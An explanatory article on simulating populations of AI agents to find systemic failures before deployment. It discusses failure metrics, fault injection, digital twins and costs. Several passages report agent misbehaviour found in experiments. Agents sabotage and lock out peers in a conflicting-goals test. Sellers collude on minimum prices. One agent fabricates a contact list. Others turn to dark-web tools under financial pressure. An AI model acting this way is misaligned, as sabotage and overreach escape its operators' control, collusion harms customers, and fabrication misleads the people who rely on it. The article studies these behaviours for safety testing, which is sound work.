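# Simulating populations of AI agents to find systemic failures before deployment

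## What a simulation of an agent ecosystem is and what it can be asked

A simulation of an agent ecosystem is a computer program that runs many software agents together in an artificial market, platform or network and records what happens to the system as a whole. People build these simulations to look for failures before the agents go into real use. The approach borrows from the social sciences, finance and software testing, and since 2023 it has also included agents that run on large language models.

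An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, in pursuit of a goal. A trading algorithm is an agent, and so is a program that reorders warehouse stock when it runs low. A language-model agent makes its decisions by calling a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls the software around the model scaffolding. This software turns the model's text into actions, feeds observations back to it, and gives it tools and a memory. Such agents can handle situations their developers never listed, which also makes them harder to predict.

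An agent ecosystem consists of many agents that affect one another through a shared market, platform or network. The agents often have different owners, who may not know of each other. A systemic failure is a large loss of function in the whole ecosystem that arises from interactions between agents, and it can occur even when no single agent is faulty.

### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

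Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and each agent connected to it requests the latest price 30 times a second (polling). One agent uses 3 per cent of the capacity, so when its developer tests it, the server answers every request and the agent passes. Thirty-three such agents send 990 requests a second, and the server still answers them all. A thirty-fourth raises the total to 1,020, which exceeds the server's capacity. All 34 agents are identical and passed the same test, and the limit of 33 is not in any agent's specification.

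Dividing 1,000 by 30 gives that number without a simulation. The outcome is harder to calculate when agents react to what happens to them. Suppose each agent resends every unanswered request a second later, on top of its 30 new ones. The server then receives 1,020 requests in the first second, 1,040 in the next and 1,060 in the one after that. By the fiftieth second, 2,000 requests arrive and the server can answer only half. This can still be worked out by hand. But if some agents slow down when the server refuses a request, others switch to a rival server, and a few run on a language model whose reactions nobody wrote down, someone has to run a simulation to find out what happens.

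Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and that errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network.

### Agent-based models

Agent-based modelling, the method for studying such interactions, predates these AI agents. The modeller specifies individual agents and how they interact, and a simulation computes the system's behaviour from them, without an equation for the system as a whole.

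In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling described a now-famous simulation he ran by hand. He placed 35 stars and 35 zeros, representing members of two groups, in random order along a line. Each member wanted at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of its own kind. At the start, 26 of the 70 were discontented. They moved in turn, from left to right, each to the nearest spot that met its demand. Their moves left a few others discontented, and after those members moved in a second round, everyone was content. By then, 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike. A line of alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone at 50 per cent, so the preferences alone do not explain the separation, which the successive moves produced. Schelling tried other random lines and usually got about six clusters of about a dozen members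 each, whatever the order of moves.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace agent-based modelling in social science back to Schelling and describe its rapid growth in the 1990s and early 2000s, as computers became widely available. It stalled after 2010, as critics objected that modellers simply assumed the rules their agents followed, and the growing supply of digital data made that harder to justify. Language models revived the method. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park and colleagues, put language-model agents into Smallville, a small simulated town resembling The Sims. *Infected Smallville* (2025), which reused the town to study how the threat of disease changes social life, says Smallville had 25 agents, who spread news of a party by inviting one another. By 2026 some simulators ran tens of thousands of agents, according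 to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). Such runs are expensive, and *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that seemingly minor design choices can change their results.

### One run, step by step

Suppose that in the polling example, 40 agents have access to the server, and each has a 0.8 probability of being active in a given run.

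The tester first sets the initial state, with 40 agents, no pending requests on the server, and the clock at zero. A random draw then determines which agents are awake, say 34 of them. Each awake agent receives an observation, which should contain only what the real agent could see. In this example, it sees the answers to its own requests, but not the other 33 agents or the load on the server. Many failures in ecosystems happen because agents lack this information.

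Each agent then decides what to do. In a model built on fixed rules, the decision is a line of code, in this case "send 30 new requests and repeat the unanswered ones". A language-model agent receives the observation as text and replies with its action. The environment, meaning everything in the simulation that is not an agent, works out the combined result of all the actions. It answers 1,000 requests, refuses 20 and moves the clock forward one second. The program logs that 1,020 requests were received and 20 refused, and records which agents were refused. Those agents observe the refusals at the next step and repeat their requests, which brings the total to 1,040. The run ends at a preset time or when the failure the tester is looking for occurs, such as half of all requests going unanswered.

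The environment can also use a language model. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library in which agents state in plain English what they intend to do. A component called the Game Master, after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, determines what happens. If the experiment involves money, the Game Master also tracks how much each agent has and can stop it from spending more.

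For language-model agents, the log also includes messages, tool calls, plans and written reasoning. Reid and colleagues warn against taking the reasoning at face value, because it may not reflect the computation that produced the agent's action, and sometimes the action plainly contradicts it.

Another run may wake only 31 agents, and the server will not overload. So the tester runs the simulation many times from the same initial state, with fresh random numbers each time, and counts how often the server overloads. In this example it overloads in about 29 per cent of runs, which is the chance that at least 34 of the 40 agents are awake. Language-model agents add further randomness, because the model samples its words and may answer the same observation differently the next time. As Reid and colleagues point out, an agent may also behave quite differently after several rounds with other agents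 than it did at the start, and checking its replies to single prompts will not reveal that.

Two further terms describe how a simulation connects to the outside world. A sandbox is a closed environment whose actions should have no effect outside it. Not every simulation is a sandbox. Concordia's Game Master, for example, can pass an agent's action on to a real app or service, where it has real effects. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system that takes in data from that system as it changes. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the model's predictions to guide decisions about the real system. The term came out of NASA around 2010, and much of the early work concerned aircraft maintenance. An exchange that already operates could have a digital twin, but an ecosystem that hasn't launched can't, because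 it produces no data yet.

### Agents under test and stand-in agents

A simulation can include both agents under test and stand-in agents. An agent under test is the same software that its owner will deploy, running inside the simulation. A stand-in agent simulates a person, company or agent that the tester cannot run directly, such as a customer or a competitor's pricing program.

A tester has to make sure that the agent under test is the same software that will be deployed. Reid and colleagues argue that changing the prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent. They suggest deliberately rewording the prompts while keeping their intent, to see whether the group's behaviour shifts. Their guide covers systems in which a single organisation controls every agent, so in principle the simulation can use the real version of each one. In an open market, a company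 can run its own agent but has to use stand-ins for nearly everything else.

It is harder to establish whether a stand-in behaves enough like what it represents. Vezhnevets and colleagues propose using language-model agents as simulated users to test real digital services. This is attractive because recruiting people is slow and expensive, but the evidence that such agents behave like people is mixed at best. Larooij and Törnberg cite findings that language models often produce exaggerated stereotypes of social groups. They also worry that a model may reproduce an event from its training text instead of generating it from the situation in the simulation. A simulated bank run, for example, could be a copy of a famous one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that even the strongest designs for imitating people get worse in interactive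 economic games, which is a problem for anyone simulating a market.

A simulation can use the same language model to run both the company's own purchasing agent and a simulated shopper. The real purchasing agent also runs on that model, whereas the shopper is a guess about how people behave. The difference is easy to forget when reading the log, because both write fluent English.

### Possibility, comparison and probability

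The least demanding question a tester can ask of a simulation is whether a failure is possible. A single run can show that it is, if every step in the run is something the real agents and the real environment could do. The stand-ins for them need not be typical. Schelling's line of stars and zeros, for example, showed that mild preferences can produce sharp separation, though Schelling called it too abstract to be a "motion picture" of real people choosing houses. A stress test is also of this kind, because it imposes a deliberately severe condition to show what would happen, without estimating how likely that condition is. The main danger is that a bug caused the failure. Larooij and Törnberg note that some published findings from agent-based models turned out to be software errors, so a claim of possibility needs verification, a check that the code does what the model's specification says.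 Even a thousand runs without the failure do not show that it is impossible.

Comparing two designs requires more of the model. Suppose the server's operator considers limiting each agent to 25 requests a second. Forty agents would then send at most 1,000 requests a second, which the server can handle, so the operator can prefer the limit without knowing how often the agents wake. The comparison is reliable only if the model's errors affect both designs in roughly the same way, and they don't when a design changes something the model leaves out. For example, agents that poll less often act on older prices, and a simulation without prices will miss this drawback of the limit.

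Estimating a probability is far harder, because the result can be very sensitive to the inputs. In the same example, the server overloads in 2.4 per cent of runs if each agent wakes with a probability of 0.7, 29 per cent at 0.8 and 90 per cent at 0.9. These figures assume that agents wake independently. If one piece of news instead wakes all 40 agents with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise none, the average number awake is the same as with independent waking at 0.8, but the server overloads in 80 per cent of runs. Agents that share a language model may well react alike, and Reid and colleagues count such correlated weakness among their main failure modes. A usable probability therefore requires good data on the inputs and how they vary together, as well as validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough about the real system for its intended use.

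Vezhnevets and colleagues accept weaker evidence for a model that only helps researchers decide where to look next than for one that guides decisions with real consequences. That seems right, though people can start using the same simulation for the second purpose without changing its code. For estimates about a specific real system, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor that grows as confidence in the simulation falls. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the size of the factor to judgement. A tester who assumed a waking probability of 0.7 when the true value was 0.8 would need a factor of twelve, and could learn that only from data on when the real agents wake.

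## Choosing the failures to look for and the shocks to apply

A simulation can count failures only after the tester has defined what counts as one. "The agents might overload the server" is too vague for any run to confirm or refute. To make it testable, the tester chooses a loss variable L, which measures the damage to the whole system in one run, and a threshold above which that damage counts as a failure. The test also needs a time horizon, at which the run stops, and a comparison run to show what happens without the shock or without the other agents.

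### Putting a number on the loss

In a version of the polling example with 30 agents, the agents together send 900 new requests a second, and the server keeps up because it can answer 1,000. The tester then switches the server off for ten seconds. L is the total time that requests spend waiting, so one request waiting for one second adds one to L. The threshold is 200,000 and the horizon is five minutes.

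When the server returns, 9,000 requests are waiting. New ones still arrive at 900 a second, which leaves a spare capacity of only 100 a second, so the server needs 90 seconds to clear the queue. Over the whole run L comes to 450,000, well above the threshold. The tester then repeats the outage with a single agent. This time 300 requests are waiting, the server clears them within a second, and L is 1,650. Thirty agents tested alone would lose 49,500 between them. The rest of the loss in the joint run is the interaction effect:

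I = L(joint run) − [L(agent 1 alone) + … + L(agent 30 alone)] = 450,000 − 49,500 = 400,500

Tests of one agent at a time would have missed 89 per cent of the damage.

The 90 seconds is the recovery time, measured from the end of the shock until the system returns to the level of the comparison run and stays there. Recovery time is a good indicator of how close a system is to its limit. With 20 agents, the server recovers in 15 seconds. With 33, which it can still serve in normal conditions, it takes 16.5 minutes, and a run that stops after five minutes would show only that the queue had not cleared.

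Measuring the interaction effect requires losses that can be added together, such as waiting times rather than percentages. It also requires that running an agent alone gives a meaningful baseline. A seller alone in a market is a monopolist, so a tester worried about price-fixing would do better to compare the price in the joint run with the price under competition.

Over many runs, the share in which L exceeds the threshold ℓ estimates the failure probability, P(L > ℓ). The average of L over those failed runs estimates the expected loss when the threshold is exceeded, E[L | L > ℓ]. A tester needs both, because two designs can each fail in 1 per cent of runs while one barely crosses the threshold and the other loses everything. Fixing the threshold before the first run also helps, because a tester who has seen the results may be tempted to put it just above the worst one.

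Banks use a measure closely related to the second one, called expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply it to fleets of AI agents. They prove that if all the agents run on the same underlying model, part of the expected shortfall remains however large the fleet grows. This is a reason to include a fault in the shared model among the shocks, but the result doesn't provide an estimate of the loss because the paper's parameters are only illustrative.

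### Faults in services and messages

A shock is a change that the tester deliberately makes to a run. Switching off a shared service, as above, shows which agents depend on it and whether their retries delay its return. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance written for Australia's industry department, recommends this kind of test, called fault injection, wherever something passes between components. The tester makes an agent unavailable, delays a reply, corrupts an intermediate result or has two tools return contradictory answers, and then checks whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. The interaction effect, described above, helps distinguish amplified faults, for which it is large, from contained ones.

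The guidance also recommends progressive testing, which starts in a sandbox with few agents and a limited set of actions and adds complexity as confidence in the safeguards grows. A failure is easier to trace among four agents than among four hundred. But a test with ten agents cannot reveal a limit of 33, so passing an early stage is weak evidence that the system will pass later ones. Repeating ordinary runs is also no substitute for applying shocks. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues argued that interventions are better suited to exploring rare failures.

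In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the messages of small teams of language-model agents, in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks such as repairing code and shopping online. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2 per cent ended in task failure. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so the researchers also calculated failure rates using only cases in which a matching run without the fault had succeeded. In those cases, teams with a single route for the evidence failed about 97 per cent of the time, while teams with a second route failed 37 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The experiment's design partly explains this advantage, because the fault struck only one of the two routes.

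A missing message usually stops the work, so somebody notices. A message that arrives with part of its content missing is more dangerous. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 76.2 per cent of the failures from such messages produced no immediate warning, compared with 20.7 per cent of failures overall. These figures depend on how failure is defined. One run counted as a failure even though the team's answer was correct, because three required pieces of evidence had gone missing. That definition would probably suit an auditor but not a customer who only wanted the answer.

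### A surge in demand

A surge in demand shows where capacity runs out and who gains from the extra business. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents and 762 businesses. The simulation accounts for every rupee. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own businesses and can set prices and wages.

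The researchers compared separate two-week runs with few and many tourists. With 12 times as many arrivals, business revenue was 4.62 times as high, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each took in 3.07 times as much on average. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. Owners changed the price of about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu items, however many tourists came. A tester who measured only revenue would have recorded a boom and missed that little or none of the extra money went to wages.

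It is less clear whether this is a finding about the agents. The agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that their design made prices sticky. They did not try reminding owners that they could raise wages. When they replaced the language model, every outcome they measured changed, and median wealth fell by 23 per cent.

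The town also shows how much the length of a run matters. After two weeks, the agents' wealth correlated at 0.964 with their starting wealth, so the distribution looked fixed. The correlation fell to 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks and to 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks.

### Hostile participants and false information

Adding a hostile participant tests whether the other agents check what they hear. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's own Claude models in which an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar. As that rate rose, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

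It matters which agent the tester corrupts. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces simulated crises back to individual agents and finds that a few of them usually account for most of the risk. A tester who corrupts one agent at random could easily miss these few.

False information can also reach every agent at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated market kept the price closer to an asset's true value than traders placing random orders did. The researchers then showed every trader the same comments, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment measures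 how readily they follow instructions as well as how readily they believe false claims.

### Contradictory goals and private knowledge

Giving agents contradictory goals tests whether they can settle a conflict that no one warned them about. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It did 120 four-hour runs per model. With every model, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work, and in many runs one agent locked the others out. Yet 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled.

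The 98 per cent figure measures only how the runs ended. In some runs, an agent won by force and then reversed its actions. On a real company's server, the damage done before the reversal would matter, so a tester should record the loss over the whole run as well as the final state.

Agents with the same goal can also fail if each knows something different. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, which rules out the explanation that the choice was too hard.

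### Identical agents starting together

Starting many copies of an agent at the same moment is an easy test to run, and it reveals failures that varied agents might avoid. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code.

A name clash is harmless, but agents that behave alike can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

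Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each told to maximise its own profit and all paying the same wholesale price. In theory, competition in such a game pushes the price down to cost. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings, so banning private messages would not have been enough to prevent coordination.

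Ross and colleagues give a formula for why adding more agents doesn't cure this. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average error of N agents then has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays constant. In tests of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. A tester can look for the same effect by running the population once with copies of one model and once with a mixture of models.

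### Collapse without a shock

Some systems fail without any outside shock. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated three situations that end well if everyone cooperates. In the first, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. In the second, eight lenders decide whether to extend a borrower's loans as they fall due. In the third, 15 backers must together pledge 14 units before a crowdfunding deadline. The researchers ran each situation five times with each of seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. In each run, a single model played every role.

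The bank fails when it cannot pay a withdrawal, or when its assets, valued at maturity, no longer cover what it owes. It holds little cash and has to sell long-term assets at a discount to pay depositors who withdraw. If all deposits are equal, it can survive eight withdrawals but not nine. No agent had instructions to cause trouble, yet 77 per cent of the bank simulations and 83 per cent of the loan simulations ended in failure. When the researchers gave the bank more cash and better returns, 17 of 20 simulations with four of the models still failed.

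The way withdrawals were decided probably contributed. In each round, depositors reported a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing directly, and the simulator drew their action from it. A depositor who reports 10 per cent every time has a 72 per cent chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If all depositors did this, about 11 would leave and the bank would fail. The depositors did not know how many rounds there were. The repeated draws can't be the whole explanation, since the average reported probability rose towards 53 per cent, but it would be worth testing a version in which depositors choose directly.

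Fu and colleagues then let the agents make binding promises to stay. The bank, borrower or founder could pay the agents for these promises or organise an unpaid agreement, or the agents could form a coalition themselves.

| Failed runs out of 35 | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Loans falling due | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
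| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In crowdfunding, paid promises look best by this count. Coalitions do better on total welfare, which also accounts for idle money, so the ranking depends on the choice of loss variable. Early promises seem to matter most. When participants had committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds, 82 per cent of runs succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent or less. But the promises also gave agents more recent information than they had in the baseline, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that information from the effect of the commitments.

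### Failures nobody put on the list

The main objection to working from a list of scenarios is that a list of outcomes finds only failures that somebody has imagined. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem in conventional risk assessment, which expects an assessor to list a system's activities in advance, when nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent. The objection is weaker for a list of shocks, because a tester can delay a message without foreseeing what the agents will do next.

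Testers can widen the search further with open-ended runs, in which they give the agents a broad task, let them work for a long time and read the logs. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. Few testers would have thought of this scenario beforehand, but they can now plant a fictitious document as a shock in the next simulation.

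Automated search, in which a program varies the conditions to find larger losses, covers far more cases than a person could, but someone has to define the loss it measures. In an open-ended run, someone has to read the output and recognise problems that nobody defined in advance. Both methods can find only the failures that the simulated environment makes possible. For example, the empty file that misled the agents in AI Village could not have existed without a shared file system.

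## Building a simulated market or platform with language-model agents

The builder of a simulation usually decides long before the first test whether to include a shared file system, a way to spread rumours or anything else that a failure might depend on. The builder chooses the agents first, because programs that only submit prices need a much simpler environment than agents that write to each other in English.

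### Choosing the agents

Agents with fixed rules need the least computing time. A laptop can apply a rule such as "if stock falls below 20, order 50" millions of times in seconds. When a run goes wrong, the tester can find the line of code behind each action. But the agent does only what the modeller wrote. A rule-based buyer ignores a false rumour unless somebody has programmed a response to rumours, and the modeller has to guess how strong that response should be.

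In reinforcement learning, the modeller writes a reward instead, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, built three kinds of trader this way, an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a small investor who follows the crowd, which share one environment and differ only in their reward. The crowd-followers had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, and the manipulators had the fewest but longest. Such agents can find strategies that nobody wrote down, but they need training, and often retraining when the market's rules change. Their decisions are also harder to explain. Zheng used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, and linked the manipulators' behaviour to short-term volatility and the position they already held. An agent rewarded for following the crowd may not behave like a real small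 investor.

For a language-model agent, the builder also has to design the memory. At each step, the software assembles a prompt from the agent's role and goal, the new observation and a selection of its memories. It has to select because a long run produces more memories than fit in a prompt. Park and colleagues' Smallville ranked memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, and gave the model only the top-ranked ones.

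A language-model agent can read a rumour, a contract or a forged certificate without a rule written for it. If a company plans to deploy a language-model agent, the agent under test must also be of this type. But every decision costs money and takes seconds, and agents that share a model vary less than people do. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first piece "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Five thousand simulated customers that run on one model may therefore hold far fewer than 5,000 independent opinions. Giving each customer a different biography helps, but it's hard to predict how much, and small changes in wording can shift the results.

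One simulation can mix all three types. It is reasonable to start with the type that needs the least compute and could still produce the failure being studied. Agents that follow fixed rules are enough to overload a server with polling. In a simulation of a rumour, the agents that read it need a language model, but the suppliers that restock their shelves probably don't.

### Building the environment

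The state of the environment is the full record of the simulated world at one moment: balances, stock, prices, unanswered requests and messages in transit. If the builder saves this full state and every agent's memory, the tester can stop a run, make two copies and apply a shock to one of them. Messages in transit are easy to forget, and a copy that loses them starts with an unintended fault.

The actions a simulation permits limit which harms can appear in it. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents whose job was to make money, across 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. Many businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could lead agents to choose different tools, often harmful ones such as activities on the dark web. Without those tools, the simulation would have recorded only the bankruptcies. But agents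 may use an illegal option simply because it is conspicuous, so the builder should also give them lawful ways out of trouble, such as taking a loan or cutting costs.

Message routing determines who learns what, and when. In a simulated market, the builder decides whether agents can write to anyone or only to businesses they find through a search. On a social platform, the recommendation algorithm does most of this routing, so a simulation without it represents a different platform.

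The order in which agents act can determine whether a simulated system recovers. In the earlier example, 34 agents each send 30 requests a second to a server that can answer 1,000. Suppose an agent leaves for a rival server as soon as more than half of its requests go unanswered in one second. If the program always serves the agents in the same order, the first 33 get all 990 of their answers and the last gets only 10 of its 30. It leaves at once, which ends the overload. If the program serves requests in random order, the 20 refusals are spread over many agents, and none is likely to reach the limit in the first 15 seconds, by which time the backlog has grown to 300 requests. A tester who had not noticed the fixed order would conclude that the system corrects itself immediately.

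When the language models run at different speeds, the builder must also decide whether a faster model acts first, as it would in a real market, or whether all actions count as simultaneous. Stock exchange simulators model delays in response time in much more detail.

Finally, the log should record exactly what each agent observed, the version of its model, its full reply and the order in which messages arrived. A model's replies can vary for the same input, so replaying a run requires feeding the recorded replies back in. These logs get large. A run with 3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) takes up roughly 12 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

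### Adding live data

To turn the simulation of an existing exchange into a digital twin, the builder adds a feed from the exchange's own records. Suppose that at noon the simulated server has 500 requests waiting and the real one reports 800. The builder could simply replace 500 with 800, but the report may be late or incomplete. A common solution is to move only part of the way:

new state = simulated state + K × (measured state − simulated state)

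With K at 0.5, the simulation continues from 650. A K closer to 1 gives the measurement more weight. If the corrections lengthen the simulated queue every day, the model's rules are probably wrong, and better starting values won't fix them.

With language-model agents, the feed can correct only part of the twin's state. The exchange records orders and prices but has no access to the instructions and memories of other companies' agents. Two agents that have placed identical orders so far may react differently to the next rumour, so a twin can match the real queue exactly even though its agents differ from the real ones. The feed should also run only from the exchange to the twin, because a twin that can send orders back is no longer isolated from the real market.

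### Running thousands or millions of agents

Simulations grew quickly after Smallville, which had 25 agents. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera ran up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft. OASIS (2024), an open-source simulator of social platforms such as X and Reddit, reached a million agents. AgentSociety (2025), from Tsinghua University, simulated the daily lives of more than 10,000 agents.

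Large runs are feasible partly because most agents are not using the language model at any given moment. In *ScaleSim*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that only a small fraction of agents in AgentSociety were active in each step. The others were carrying out earlier decisions, such as walking to work. But each agent also has its own data, including stored computations for the fixed part of its prompt, and the graphics processor that runs the model cannot hold this data for every agent at once.

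Suppose there is room for the data of two agents. Agent 1 has just begun a long task, Agent 2 is about to finish a short one, and now Agent 3 needs the model. An ordinary system knows only when each agent last used the model. It may remove Agent 2's data, and then have to load it again moments later. ScaleSim instead estimates how soon each agent will need the model, a quantity that Pan and colleagues call invocation distance:

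D = min(D_action, D_interaction)

The first term is the time left in the agent's current action. The second is the time until it could meet another agent, which would interrupt the action and require a new decision. If an agent has 60 seconds of walking left, but another agent is 30 metres away and the gap is closing at 3 metres a second, D is 10 seconds. The system removes the data of agents with a large D and loads the data of agents with a small D before they need it. For a rumour spreading through a network, the number of links between an agent and the source serves the same purpose as D. Pan and colleagues measured speeds up to 1.74 times those of SGLang, a widely used system for running language models.

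Scheduling is another source of delay. If every agent must finish a step before any can start the next, one 20-second reply makes the step take 20 seconds, even if the other 4,999 replies take two. Asynchronous scheduling lets an agent continue without waiting for those that cannot affect it. AI Metropolis (2024) does this by running some agents ahead of others. Pan and colleagues object that it assumes that what happens while an agent carries out an action does not affect its next call to the model. They say many simulations violate this assumption. Markets are one example, because one seller's new price can change every buyer's next decision, and a buyer that has run ahead would be using an outdated price.

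AgentTorch, a simulation framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reduces the number of decisions the language model has to make by sharing behaviour within groups. In a 2024 simulation of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic, its developers represented 8.4 million residents but queried the model only about types of resident, defined by characteristics such as age. The answers gave each type a probability of, for example, staying at home, and the simulation then made a separate random draw for each resident.

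The separate draw matters a great deal for systemic failures because it treats the members of a group as independent. In the polling example, that assumption alone made the difference between an overload in 29 per cent of runs and one in 80 per cent. Real agents that share a model probably fall somewhere in between, but a tester who groups them this way to save money assumes independence without checking it. Before grouping agents, a tester can run a few dozen individually and measure how often they act alike.

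### When the number of agents changes the result

A larger population is worth paying for only if it changes the result. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, in which it clearly did. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, yet most of the ten models tended to follow it, and whole groups often ended in agreement.

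The researchers found that all the models followed one mathematical law, the same as in a physical model of a ferromagnet, with a single number that differed between them. They call it the majority force. In the textbook version of the ferromagnet, the probability of choosing option A is

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × m))

where β is the force and m is the share of the group on A minus the share on B. Take 100 agents of which 60 have chosen A, so that m is 0.2. With β at 2, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 69 per cent. That is more than 60, so the majority tends to grow. With β at 0.5 the probability is 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. The switch happens at β = 1. If the force weakens as a group gets larger, there is a size at which it falls below 1, and larger groups will almost never agree.

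The estimated limits were about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group in the experiment. A tester who ran 50 GPT-4o agents would have expected a consensus, but 500 of them would be very unlikely to reach one. These models are old, and more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so the specific limits are of little use for current agents. The agents' choice also had no correct answer and no consequences, and no agent had private information. The experiment is good evidence that group size can reverse a result, but weak evidence about the size at which this would happen in a market.

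Group size also mattered when Anthropic had 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. The share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell as groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models opened 876 and 980 proposals and completed few of them. Newer models completed most of theirs. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did so largely by staying out of each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with much shared work. Testing the older models with only ten agents would have missed most of the problem, and counting completed changes would not have shown how the newer models avoided it.

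The same test is worth running at several sizes, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 agents, to see whether the loss per agent levels off. If it does, a larger run is unlikely to change much, although a fixed limit such as server capacity can still cause a sudden failure at larger sizes. If the loss is still rising at 300 agents, that may justify paying for a run with 3,000.

### What a series of runs costs

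A simulation with 5,000 agents that each make 200 decisions, at 3,000 tokens per decision, uses 3 billion tokens per run. At an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens, one run costs $1,500, but a tester who compares 20 designs and runs each 30 times needs 600 runs, which cost $900,000.

The number of tokens per decision is easy to underestimate. If the prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and each decision adds 100 tokens of history that are never removed, the prompt averages 10,950 tokens over 200 decisions.

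| Set-up | One run | 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 agents, 3,000 tokens per decision | $1,500 | $900,000 |
| The same agents, with a history that keeps growing | $5,475 | $3,285,000 |
| 250 language-model agents, 4,750 with fixed rules | $75 | $45,000 |
| 5,000 agents in 50 groups with shared behaviour | $15 | $9,000 |

One of the cheap options saves money by assuming that most participants follow simple rules, and the other by assuming that members of a group differ only by chance. Faster software avoids such assumptions about behaviour but saves less. A 1.74-times speed-up would cut the $1,500 to about $860 at best for a tester who rents processors by the hour, and would save nothing for one who pays a provider per token.

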